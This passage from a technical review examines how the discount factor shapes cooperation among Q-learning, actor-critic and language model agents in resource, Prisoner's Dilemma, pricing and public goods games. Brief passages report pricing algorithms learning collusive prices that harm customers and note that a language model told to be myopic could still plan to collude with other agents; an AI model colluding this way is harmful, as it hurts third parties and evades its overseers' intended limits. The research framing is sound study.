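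The long-run payoffs at m = −5 show how the discount factor γ changes the game. Each is the discounted return multiplied by 1−γ, which makes it comparable to a yearly payoff.

| γ | T | R | P | S | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.66 | 1 | −1.45 | −2.50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.98 | 0.32 | 1 | −2.52 | −3.00 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.998 | −3.62 | 1 | −4.53 | −4.48 | cooperation is always better |

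At γ = 0.95 the agents should defect. At γ = 0.98 greed disappears because T is below R, but fear remains. The game becomes a coordination problem where an agent should cooperate if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above about 42 per cent. At γ = 0.998 fear disappears too. Barfuss calls these regimes tragedy, coordination and comedy.

The boundaries are properties of the game and hold for any agent that maximises its discounted return, however it learned to. Learning matters most in the coordination regime, where both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the 2020 paper also used an actor-critic method to study how agents learn.

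### When patience is not enough

The severity of the collapse determines how much patience can do. With the same parameters, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Payoff after collapse (m) | Lowest γ for cooperating with a cooperator | Lowest γ for cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.985 | none |
| −5 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| −10 | 0.945 | 0.969 |
| −20 | 0.894 | 0.917 |

If an agent loses less than about 4 per year from the collapse, no discount factor makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. Even an agent that barely discounts future rewards can expect only about 50 more years of prosperity if its partner always defects, which limits the benefit of its own restraint.

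Each agent's choice depends on its own γ, so the table also covers pairs with different discount factors. Suppose m = −5 and the agents have γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.95. The agent with γ = 0.95 defects whatever its partner does. The agent with γ = 0.99 would cooperate with a cooperator, but it would need a γ of 0.995 to cooperate with a defector, so it also defects. If its γ were 0.998, it would cooperate and the other agent would exploit it.

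If the degraded environment gives a higher reward than cooperation does, both agents may prefer to defect until the environment collapses. With these parameters, this happens when m is above 50 − 49γ, which is 3.45 at γ = 0.95 and 1.49 at γ = 0.99. Patience makes collapse more attractive here because a patient agent is more willing to wait for the higher reward that follows. This regime does not describe a climate catastrophe, which would not leave people better off than cooperation, but an AI agent could face something like it if its designers set the reward in the degraded state too high.

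More actors make cooperation harder. An actor among N causes only 1/N of the collapse risk but saves nearly the whole cost c by defecting. When N is large, cooperating with cooperators is worthwhile only if the loss per year from collapse is greater than

N · c(1−γ)/q

The factor r drops out because an actor gets back only r/N of its own contribution. This agrees with Barfuss and colleagues' result for large groups, where the critical impact of collapse tends to a fixed amount per actor that does not depend on r. With the parameters above and γ = 0.99, that amount is 2.5. For a hundred actors, a collapse must therefore reduce each actor's payoff by nearly 250 a year to deter a lone defector, or 50 times the cost of cooperating. With two actors, a loss of about 2 is enough. A higher γ lowers the amount per actor, but the required loss still grows with N.

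### Letting the environment retaliate

In the ecological public good, agents affect one another's payoffs both directly and through the environment. In the model from *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, 2024), they interact only through the environment. According to an exercise in Barfuss's course, each agent chooses between conserving, which has a lower payoff, and intensifying, which has a higher one but raises the risk of collapse by q/2. In the degraded state, both agents receive the lowest payoff until the environment recovers.

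Set the payoff for intensifying to 1, that for conserving to 0.5 and that after a collapse to 0, with a recovery probability of 0.1 per step. The thresholds are then as follows:

| Collapse probability if both intensify (q) | Lowest γ for conserving if the other conserves | Lowest γ for conserving if the other intensifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none |
| 0.2 | 0.976 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.811 | 0.909 |
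| 0.7 | 0.484 | 0 |

When q is 0.1, the environment is too robust for restraint to be worthwhile at any γ. At 0.4, the agents pass through the same three regimes as before as γ rises. At 0.7, an agent with γ below 0.484 should do the opposite of what the other does, as in Chicken, because the environment is likely to collapse immediately if both intensify. The same rise in γ can thus have no effect, create a coordination problem or remove a conflict, depending on how easily the environment collapses.

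Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived similar conditions for Q-learning agents that sometimes explore at random. In their game, cooperating costs c and gives the other agent a benefit of b_A in a productive state or b_B in a degraded one. The environment becomes or stays productive only if both cooperate. The policy of cooperating in the productive state and defecting in the degraded one is stable when γ > c/b_A. It works like grim trigger, except that the degraded state records the defection, so the agents need no memory. A single random defection ends cooperation until both agents happen to cooperate again.

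Agents that cooperate in both states restore the environment in a single step, so random mistakes do less harm. A defector then saves c but loses the difference between the two benefits one step later, which gives the condition

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1.5, the thresholds for γ are 1/3 for the grim policy and 2/3 for the forgiving one. In simulations that began with defection, the agents consistently learned the forgiving policy. If b_B were 2, no γ would support the forgiving policy, because a defector loses little when the degraded environment is nearly as good as the productive one.

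Geng and colleagues found a comparable limit on group size. In a public goods game where defectors may degrade the environment and only full cooperation restores it, always cooperating is stable if the group has fewer than

r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

members and γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. Here r_A and r_B are the factors that multiply contributions in the two states. With r_A = 3 and r_B = 1.5, a group of four can cooperate if γ is above 2/3, but a group of five cannot at any γ.

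### Missing information, noise and exploration

The agents in these games know which state the environment is in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* notes that many studies of cooperation in changing environments assume this. A result from Geng and colleagues suggests how much more patient agents might need to be when they lack information. In their model of reputation, agents refuse to help partners with a bad reputation, but learn a partner's reputation only with probability d. Helping partners in good standing is stable if γd > c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit of being helped. If b is twice c, agents that always know the reputation need a γ above 0.5, and those that know it 60 per cent of the time need a γ above about 0.83. When they know it half the time or less, no γ is high enough. Reputation is not a shared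 resource, so this result is only an analogy for agents that cannot see the state of an orchard.

Ordinary learners, unlike the chance-free ones, can also leave a stable outcome. Geng and colleagues show that the random fluctuations in learning shrink with the square root of the batch size, the number of interactions between updates. In a one-shot Stag Hunt, agents that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when batches were small. The expected time to switch grows exponentially with batch size, so the agents of Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, which learn from infinite batches, never switch, and their starting policy determines which of the two stable outcomes they reach. Small batches do not promote cooperation in every setting, since agents in Gathering and Wolfpack defected less when they learned from a larger store of experience.

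Deliberate exploration can also remove the dependence on the starting policy. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses actor-critic agents that receive a bonus for varying their choices. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with environmental feedback, a moderate bonus eliminated the defecting outcome, and the agents could reach cooperation from any starting policy. The bonus weakens a strong preference for defecting, so the environment stays prosperous more often and cooperating becomes more valuable. The effect depends on γ, because a prosperous environment makes cooperation worthwhile only for agents that give enough weight to future rewards.

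## Repeated games with Q-learning and language model agents

In the small resource games, a degraded environment could hurt a defector even if the other agents remembered nothing. In a repeated matrix game, the payoffs for each pair of actions never change, so a defection has later consequences only if the other player remembers it and responds. This makes repeated games the most direct test of the reciprocity threshold. They are also quick to simulate, and researchers have varied γ more systematically in them than in any grid world.

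### Twelve versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had pairs of Q-learning algorithms and pairs of people play the same games. A player earns 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 when both defect, and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The payoff for mutual cooperation, R, is 32, 40 or 48. The discount factor γ is 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 or 0.95, which gives effective horizons of 2, 4, 10 and 20 rounds.

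Each algorithm remembers only what both players did in the previous round. It keeps eight estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting after each of the four possible outcomes. It begins by moving at random and gradually explores less, until exploration falls below 1 per cent of moves after about 200,000 rounds in the baseline setting. Training stops when neither algorithm's preferred move after any outcome has changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The pair then plays 1,000 more rounds without learning, and the cooperation rate is measured only over those rounds. Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs for each game.

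In the human games, the probability of another round serves as the discount factor γ. The researchers ran four of the games with 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments.

The table gives the cooperation rates. The trust column shows how likely the partner must be to play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for opening with cooperation to be worthwhile. The algorithms in the "more exploration" column tried each move at random about 1,000 times after each outcome, compared with about 20 times in the baseline. Their cooperation rates are calculated from the reported gaps between them and the human players.

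| R | γ | Reciprocity threshold | Trust needed | Algorithms, baseline | Algorithms, more exploration | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | never worthwhile | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 81% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 22% | 9% | 0% | 36% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 10% | 38% | 8% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 72% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 27% | 0.4% | 0% | 60% |
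| 40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 9% | 39% | 20% | 80% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 5% | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 38% | 3% | 0% | 45% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 16% | 31% | 27% | 68% |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 6% | 66% | 81% | 89% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 3% | 60% | 91% | 88% |

Only the first game has a γ below its threshold, and no baseline pair cooperated there. But the algorithms also rarely cooperated in games where γ was far above the threshold. With R = 40, a γ of 0.75 is nearly twice what grim trigger requires, yet the algorithms cooperated on only 0.4 per cent of moves. With R = 48, even a player who gives future rounds very little weight has reason to cooperate with a reciprocator, but at γ = 0.5 the rate was 3 per cent. In these experiments, γ had to be above the threshold for cooperation, but the threshold was a poor guide to how high γ needed to be.

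The required trust, listed in the trust column, predicts the baseline algorithms' behaviour much better. They hardly cooperated in any game where it exceeds 25 per cent, and below that their cooperation rose almost in step as the required trust fell. Required trust matters even though the algorithms hold no beliefs about their partners, because it also measures how much a cooperator loses when the other player defects. Early in training, an algorithm often plays with a partner that moves at random or has already learned to defect.

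People cooperated more than the baseline algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was significant in eight. The gap was widest at R = 40 and γ = 0.75, where people cooperated on 60 per cent of moves. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people can infer a partner's intentions and have a lifetime of practice, while an algorithm starts with no experience. The human figures also include rounds in which people were still learning the game, so the two sets of rates are not fully comparable.

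### What the algorithms learned to play

When γ was at least 0.9 and R at least 40, between 83 and 95 per cent of people's estimated strategies were forms of grim trigger or tit-for-tat. The algorithms also learned tit-for-tat, but almost never grim trigger. Many learned a strategy that people hardly used, Pavlov (also called win-stay-lose-shift), which cooperates after both players make the same move.

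The most common strategy at the highest values was one that Kasberger and colleagues had not seen described before, which they call win-shift-lose-shift. It cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round, so two algorithms that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48 they average 36.5 points per round, compared with 48 for steady cooperation. The strategy is never an equilibrium, because a player who defects in the cooperative round earns 50 instead of R, and both players defect in the next round just as they would have anyway.

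Kasberger and colleagues explain how two learners can still end up cooperating. If both always defect, the value each assigns to defecting after mutual defection drifts down as it receives payoffs of 25, and may fall below its untested estimate for cooperating. If both switch at about the same time, each earns the mutual cooperation payoff R, which reinforces the switch. Exploration then fades before either has learned what would happen if it defected alone.

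The payoffs may explain why this happens mostly at R = 48. Defecting in the cooperative round gains 18 points at R = 32, 10 at R = 40 and only 2 at R = 48. At γ = 0.95, the strategy's share at these values of R was 2, 9 and 64 per cent respectively. A high γ also makes the error harder to correct. If an algorithm still values the aftermath of a lone defection as if mutual defection would follow for ever, when in fact the cycle would resume, then at R = 48 it underestimates the value of defecting by about 8 points at γ = 0.5 and about 213 at γ = 0.95. Both errors are large enough to hide a gain of 2, but random exploration has to correct a much larger one at γ = 0.95.

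The cycle explains the one case in the baseline results where cooperation fell as γ rose. At R = 48, the cooperation rate fell from 66 to 60 per cent as γ rose from 0.90 to 0.95, while the share of win-shift-lose-shift grew from 56 to 64 per cent. The fall depends on how the algorithms learn. Cooperation rose slightly, from 68 to 70 per cent, with the more optimistic starting estimates used in earlier pricing research, and from 81 to 91 per cent with more exploration. It still fell when the algorithms had a memory of two or three rounds. Kasberger and colleagues point out that human cooperation also dipped between the same two games, but by about one percentage point, far less than the differences between groups within a game.

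### Exploration, learning rates and changing partners

More exploration raised cooperation where γ and R were both high and lowered it elsewhere. At γ = 0.95, for example, it increased the cooperation rate at R = 40 from 55 to 85 per cent, slightly above the human rate, and cut the rate at R = 32 from 38 to 8 per cent.

The explanation may lie in Pavlov, which became the most common strategy as exploration increased. Pavlov punishes a defection for one round and then forgives it. A player who defects on it earns 50, then 25, and then returns to cooperation, so cooperating is the better choice if

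R + γR ≥ 50 + 25γ, that is, if γ ≥ (50−R)/(R−25)

The threshold is 0.087 at R = 48 and 0.667 at R = 40. At R = 32 it is 2.6, so Pavlov can't sustain cooperation at any discount factor. Kasberger and colleagues describe Pavlov as an equilibrium at R = 32 and γ = 0.95, and note that 92 per cent of the exploratory algorithms nevertheless always defected there. By this calculation Pavlov is not an equilibrium there, and the algorithms that explored enough to learn the payoff from defection were right to abandon it.

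In another test, the algorithms made at least 5 per cent of their moves at random throughout training, and cooperation changed more abruptly with γ. At R = 40, the cooperation rate was 3 per cent at γ = 0.90 and 74 per cent at γ = 0.95, so most of the change came as the effective horizon went from 10 to 20 rounds. At R = 32, the rate never exceeded 0.4 per cent.

The learning rate had a much smaller average effect than γ. Across all the games with one round of memory, going from the lowest to the highest learning rate tested added about 2 percentage points of cooperation, while going from the lowest to the highest γ added about 40. The learning rate could still matter a good deal in a single game. At γ = 0.90 (a horizon of 10 rounds) and R = 40, cooperation was 39 per cent with the baseline learning rate of 0.15, about 20 per cent with 0.25, and about 16 per cent with 0.05. Conclusions about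 the effect of this horizon would therefore depend heavily on which learning rate was tested.

Cooperation also depends on how partners are matched. In the main experiment, two algorithms play each other throughout training, whereas people in laboratories change partners whenever a game ends. Kasberger and colleagues therefore also trained algorithms in groups of ten, with games that ended at random and new partners each time. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except at γ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, probably because it depends on two particular algorithms gradually coordinating with each other, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Learning also took longer in groups of ten, so changing partners may not fully explain these differences. Restarting the game at random while keeping the same pair together made little difference.

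The reciprocity threshold is the same in both arrangements, since grim trigger only requires the current partner to remember past play. The algorithms needed a higher discount factor in the larger groups because they had to learn among nine changing partners.

### The same patience supports high prices

Kasberger and colleagues took their baseline settings from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing products. The algorithms often learned to charge collusive prices. When one algorithm cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually recovered, much as they would if sellers punished the cut and then went back to colluding.

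A pricing game with only two prices can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that two sellers each earn 40 per period if both charge the high price and 25 if both charge the low one, and that a seller who undercuts the other earns 50. The threat of a lasting price war deters undercutting if γ is at least 0.40, the same threshold as for cooperation at R = 40. Patience therefore sustains high prices between competitors just as it sustains cooperation between partners, but high prices also harm customers, whose losses the payoffs leave out.

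A lower γ can therefore prevent useful cooperation as well as collusion, depending on how tempting it is to defect. At γ = 0.75, the baseline algorithms cooperated on 31 per cent of moves at R = 48 and never at R = 32, where defection is more tempting. A developer who chose that value would prevent a cartel in which undercutting is very profitable but might not prevent one in which it gains little. The same value would also prevent useful cooperation when the temptation to defect is strong.

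Low values of γ may not keep prices low. According to Kasberger and colleagues, collusion in Calvano's pricing game increased with γ when γ was relatively high, but the relationship was not monotonic overall. So over some lower range of γ, more myopic algorithms colluded more.

Retaliation is unlikely to explain high prices at a low γ, because a myopic seller gives little weight to future punishment. Side effects of the learning process are a more likely explanation. Kasberger and colleagues cite several studies in which Q-learners without memory cooperated, although such agents can't retaliate and their only equilibrium is mutual defection. One of these studies attributes this cooperation to a coupling between the two learners' estimates, which leads them to cooperate at the same time.

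A related study found that the updating rule can determine whether prices stay above the competitive level. With ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the estimate for the price the seller charged, prices stayed above that level. When the algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, prices quickly fell to it. This suggests that a developer who wants to prevent collusion could change what the algorithms learn from instead of their discount factor. The study's sellers offered identical products, but updating this way would probably weaken accidental cooperation in other games too.

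### Public goods in large populations

Retaliation between two players is simple because each knows who defected. In a large population, an agent that stops cooperating also hurts neighbours who cooperated. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies 10,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent plays a game with its four neighbours and can contribute at a cost of 1. The contributions are multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among the five players. If r is below 5, an agent gets back only part of its own contribution, so it earns more in that round by contributing nothing. Before choosing, it sees only whether its neighbours are mostly cooperators, mostly defectors or evenly split.

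At γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, cooperation appeared once r exceeded about 3.29. When the agents instead copied more successful neighbours, r had to exceed about 4.59. Zheng and colleagues also varied the discount factor and the learning rate together. Cooperation emerged when γ was high and the learning rate low, and failed when agents were short-sighted or gave too much weight to recent experience. They attribute the cooperation to agents that contribute when most of their neighbours defect, because a neighbourhood in which everyone defects yields no payoff from then on.

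Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, gave the agents more information and derived the effect of γ explicitly. Each agent knows what it did in a group's last round and how many of the others contributed, and it can act differently in each of the five groups it belongs to. Let m be the share of its own contribution that an agent gets back, which is r/5. At the point where cooperation first appears, two patterns compete. In one, nobody contributes and everyone earns nothing. In the other, an agent that has just benefited from someone else's contribution contributes in the next round, then benefits again, and so on. Contributing costs the agent 1−m, and benefiting brings it m, so the second pattern is worthwhile if

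γm ≥ 1 − m, that is, if m ≥ 1/(1+γ)

| γ | Lowest share of its own contribution an agent must get back | Equivalent r in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

A fully myopic agent contributes only when it gets back at least as much as it puts in, and then there is no dilemma. A higher γ can lower the required return by up to half, and most of that reduction comes by γ = 0.9. The full formula also accounts for random moves, which raise the required return slightly. It gives 0.531 for the main setting, where cooperation in the simulations started at about 0.533, and it also matched the simulations at other values of γ.

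The condition marks only where cooperation begins. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the level of cooperation jumped again at a return of about 0.80, a second threshold for which they have no formula. Between the two thresholds, the agents' behaviour averaged over time formed a chessboard pattern, with agents who mostly contributed next to agents who mostly free-rode.

Zheng and colleagues found an exception to the benefit of patience when agents could opt out. An agent that opts out earns a fixed payoff of 1, whatever the others do. When everyone in a group contributes, each agent earns r−1, which is more than 1 once r is above 2. Consistent with this, cooperation appeared at r of about 2.02. The option also kept defectors rare, because an agent surrounded by them could leave.

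Cooperation increased steadily with the discount factor γ at r = 2.05 and r = 2.66, but for r between about 2.13 and 2.50, it peaked at an intermediate γ. In that range, raising r, which makes the public good more productive, reduced cooperation, while about half of the agents continued to opt out.

Zheng and colleagues attribute both effects to uncertainty. In this interval, agents come to value defecting and opting out almost equally and switch between them. This makes each agent's neighbourhood harder to predict and its estimates of future reward less reliable, and a high γ gives those estimates more weight. The agents' value estimates for the two options do cross over. However, the simulations did not directly test the explanation by holding the neighbours' behaviour fixed and checking whether the harm from a high γ disappears.

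Patience therefore helps when the future rounds an agent values are reasonably predictable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player eventually settles into a fixed strategy, but in a population where thousands of agents keep exploring and switching strategies, an agent may learn little from one round about the next.

### Language models that are told a discount factor

A language model agent can receive a discount factor in its instructions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the donation study mentioned with Gathering, has such agents play a game in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The two then switch roles and are matched with new partners. No pair meets twice, so agents cannot retaliate directly, and only an agent that has heard of a donor's generosity can repay it.

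Suppose that everyone knows the full history and gives only to those who have never refused. An agent that gives loses c in one round and receives b in the next, and the pattern repeats. The discounted value of giving is then (γb−c)/(1−γ²), which is positive if γ > c/b. The same trade-off arises in the public goods population of Li and colleagues, where an agent contributes in one round and benefits in the next. The condition γ > c/b also matches the one Geng and colleagues found for reputation when agents always know their partners' standing.

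At discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, the recipient of a gift must therefore gain at least 10, 2 and 1.01 times what the donor gives up. The study proves that cooperation can also be an equilibrium under the same condition when only the recipient sees what the donor did and then tells everyone, as long as agents act on the reports. Universal defection remains an equilibrium.

Two changes make cooperation irrational at any discount factor. If the game has a known last round, no donor has a reason to give in that round, so none has a reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first. If nobody but the pair ever learns what the donor did, refusing doesn't reduce what the donor receives later. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested the second case as a baseline. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick never gave, as the theory predicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8 per cent of the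 time, and GPT-4o Mini 36 per cent.

No value of the discount factor γ justifies GPT-4o Mini's donations, so they were not a response to it. Chat models often gave more than their instructions to pursue their own interest would support, whereas reasoning models tended to give when reputation made it worthwhile and withhold otherwise. The usual finding that the models cooperate more at a higher γ therefore combines a response to the incentive with a willingness to give that has little to do with it.

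An earlier version of Kasberger and colleagues' paper, from 2023, included Prisoner's Dilemma games between copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model's cooperation rate did not respond to the discount factor or to R, although both affected cooperation among people and Q-learners. Later models clearly do better, at least when they are built to reason, but a stated γ affects a model's play only if the model works out what γ implies.

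### Stated and trained horizons

The discount factor affects a Q-learner's behaviour only by shaping its value estimates during training. At γ = 0.5, a payoff ten rounds away has a weight of about 0.001, so the algorithm has almost no information about it to act on. A language model told to use γ = 0.5 can still foresee that payoff as well as before, and is only meant to give it less weight.

A language model reads its discount factor γ from the prompt, so it can misread or ignore it in ways that a Q-learner can't. It might treat 0.5 as the probability that the game continues, or give more weight to a cooperative reputation than to the discounting formula. Changing γ in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.99 may also change the agent's next move. In Kasberger and colleagues' experiment, changing γ after training would have had no effect, because the algorithms had stopped updating and played the moves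 they had learned.

Q-learners and language models also reach cooperation differently. A Q-learner has to find a cooperative pattern by trial and error and learn that it lasts, which is why even patient algorithms so often ended in mutual defection. A language model can infer before the first round that reciprocity is worthwhile and offer to cooperate at once. It can also infer that the others will defect, as the language model agents in Harvest did when they stopped leaving apples to regrow.

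Language model agents and Q-learners also get information about future rounds in different ways. In the baseline results of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the models' discounted returns are about 7.7 times their average reward per round, which fits a game of eight rounds at γ = 0.99. If so, about 92 per cent of the discounted weight in the supposedly endless game fell after play had stopped, and the models had to rely on being told that the game would continue. A Q-learner, by contrast, bases its estimates largely on rounds it has played, although it may stop exploring before it has learned what follows a lone defection.

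A cooperation rate at a stated γ therefore measures how a model interprets an instruction, and is only weak evidence of what the same model would do if training had given it a short horizon. Telling an agent to be myopic may change its choices in a test, but it can still plan far ahead, including to collude with other agents if its instructions or circumstances make that attractive.

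## How the discount factor changes learning itself

Changing γ changes agents' incentives, but it also changes how they learn. The learning rule multiplies an estimate by γ, so changing γ alters how large the estimates are, how noisy they are and how long they take to settle, even for an agent alone in its environment. In a social dilemma, both the incentives and these learning effects can change how much agents cooperate. Some of the stranger results, such as the patient wolves that hunted alone, may be due more to learning than to incentives.

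### Larger, noisier and slower estimates

Suppose a Q-learning agent earns 1 on every step, starts with estimates of zero and has a learning rate of 0.1. Its estimates climb slowly because each update relies on the estimate for the next state, which is also too low. The table shows how long an estimate takes to come within 1 per cent of the true value. It also shows how much the discounted return varies if rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and how far off the estimate ends up if every update target is 0.01 too high.

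| γ | True value | Updates needed | Standard deviation of the return | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 460 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 4,600 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 46,000 | 22 | 10 |

An experimenter who gives every agent the same number of training steps effectively trains the patient ones much less. Noise makes this worse, because an agent needs about 95 times as many samples at γ = 0.999 as at 0.9 to detect that one action earns a single apple more than another.

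The last column comes from the way Q-learning updates each estimate using another, which passes errors along. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. An error that is the same for every action is harmless because it doesn't change their ranking, but errors usually differ between actions. At γ = 0.99, a steady error of 0.01 per step adds up to the reward for eating one apple.

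Scale matters most for neural networks, because their learning rates and other settings suit values of a certain size. Mohamed and colleagues raised the return of selfish Harvest agents by 43 per cent just by rescaling their rewards, and changing γ rescales the value estimates too. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, saw a similar effect in a single-agent task, where a deep Q-network adjusts the settings of an optimisation program as it runs. In one version, they subtracted a constant from every reward to encourage exploration. In an endless game, subtracting 3 per step lowers every value by 30 at γ = 0.9 and by 300 at γ = 0.99. With the shifted rewards, the network's gradients, which set the size of its corrections, stayed normal at γ = 0.9 but became very large at 0.99 and above. The agents still did best at 0.99, so scale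 alone did not decide how well they learned.

### Where the data stop

Researchers usually cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000. If the code treats the cutoff as a true ending, the last update includes no future reward. An agent that doesn't observe the time step then learns as if the game had a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending on every step, which lowers its effective discount factor from γ to 0.999γ. For a Q-learner that earns 1 per step, the estimated value settles at 9.9 instead of 10 when γ is 0.9, at 91 instead of 100 when γ is 0.99, and at 500 instead of 1,000 when γ is 0.999. The cutoff therefore shortens the horizon most for patient agents, halving it when γ is 0.999.

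The programmer can avoid this by keeping the estimated value of the next state when time runs out, or by showing the agent the clock, as Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) did in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. In Harvest, an agent that sees the clock can learn to strip the orchard just before the end. That is the right choice if the game really ends there, but it is misleading if the experimenter meant the episode to represent part of a longer game.

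Actor-critic agents have a second cut-off at the end of each rollout. Rewards after that point count only through the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values. With the 256-step rollouts that Mohamed and colleagues chose, the critic's estimate has about 8 per cent of the weight at the first step of a rollout when γ = 0.99, and 77 per cent when γ = 0.999. Raising γ without lengthening the rollout makes the agent rely more heavily on the critic, whose estimates are poor early in training.

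Many implementations shorten the horizon further with generalized advantage estimation, which multiplies γ by a second factor, commonly 0.95, when assigning credit to earlier actions. The product is 0.94 at γ = 0.99 and 0.949 at γ = 0.999, so direct credit reaches back about 17 and 20 steps respectively. If an agent leaves an apple unpicked and a neighbouring apple regrows 200 steps later, the regrowth falls far outside both ranges. The agent can learn the connection only if the critic has already learned that a fuller orchard is worth more.

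### Discounting in the critic but not in the actor

In an actor-critic method, the actor is the part that chooses actions. In theory, the actor's update for an action at step t has a weight of γᵗ, in addition to the discounting in the critic's value estimates. At γ = 0.99, the 300th step gets 5 per cent of the first step's weight. Common implementations drop this weight but keep the critic's discounting, so every step of the episode counts equally in the actor's update.

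An agent trained this way at γ = 0.9 learns to look about ten steps ahead from its current state. An agent that maximised its discounted return from the start of the episode would give almost no weight to rewards after the first few dozen steps. The payoffs in the definition of a sequential social dilemma are discounted returns from a starting state, so they do not exactly describe what A3C and PPO agents learn to pursue.

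Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the update without the outer factor need not follow the gradient of any objective. They also built an example in which this update leads to the worst possible behaviour. The agent has γ = 0 and must use the same probability of choosing action A in every state. At the first step, A earns 1 and B loses 1. At the second step, B earns 4 more than A immediately but 196 less once the final reward is included. Both a fully myopic agent that cares about the first step and a fully patient agent should choose A. But the update adds the two immediate differences, 2 in favour of A and 4 in favour of B, and drives the agent towards B. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight widely used algorithms, including A3C and PPO, and found that only one of the eight papers acknowledged leaving the factor out.

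The harm may be small in practice. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual update still reaches the best policy if the agent stores a separate policy for each state, receives exact updates and can start an episode in any state. The example with A and B violates the first condition because it uses one probability for every state, and a neural network violates it to some degree because it shares weights across states. The paper also shows that the gap between the usual update direction and the correct one shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1. Lowering γ in an actor-critic sweep therefore shortens the agents' horizon and can also move the update direction further from the correct one. These results cover a single agent, and nobody seems to have extended them to several agents learning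 together.

Zhang and colleagues tested the missing factor on two simulated robots at six discount factors each, twelve tasks in all. They scored the agents by discounted return, which should favour the theoretically correct version, but the usual version, which omits the factor, did better in eight tasks. They suggest that later steps help the network learn useful features even when those steps barely affect the score. To check this, they reversed the sign of all rewards after the point where γᵗ falls below 0.05, roughly step 300 at γ = 0.99. This made learning from later steps misleading, and the correct version did much better in ten of the twelve tasks.

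### Best values below 1 without a social dilemma

If cooperation in a group peaks at an intermediate γ, the cause may not be the game, because single agents show similar peaks. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, used SARSA to train one agent to collect 40 rewards on a 25 by 25 grid, with ten values of γ from 0.5 to 1. The rewards formed two clusters, whose spread varied between experiments. The agent's score was its undiscounted total reward, averaged over ten runs, so later rewards counted as much as earlier ones. The best γ was 0.938 for compact clusters, a horizon of 16 steps, and 0.969 for spread-out ones, a horizon of 32. The best γ was also higher when each cluster contained fewer rewards.

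A low γ probably helps here because going to the nearest reward is a good rule that is easy to learn. The agent's table also records only its position and direction, not which rewards it has already taken, so an agent with a long horizon may value squares that are now empty. In Harvest, apples become scarcer and more scattered as a group eats them, so the γ at which even a lone forager would learn best may shift during a run.

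In the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared critics with γ from 0.95 to 1 over 30 runs each, again scoring agents by undiscounted reward. A value below 1 was best in all six tasks. To test whether noise explained this, they trained an agent's critic on one-step targets, which are less noisy than full returns. At γ = 1, this agent did better than the standard version in four tasks, so noise was part of the problem, but it still did better with γ below 1. In a further test, the critic predicted the undiscounted sum of rewards over a fixed window of steps, and the best window was usually shorter than the episode. When the network had to learn the predictions for all window lengths at once, the short windows lost their advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that long horizons also require features that are harder to learn.

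| Study | Task | Best γ among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Samiei and colleagues | foraging, compact clusters | 0.938 |
| Samiei and colleagues | foraging, spread-out clusters | 0.969 |
| Samiei and colleagues | four rooms with a large reward that expires | 0.992 |
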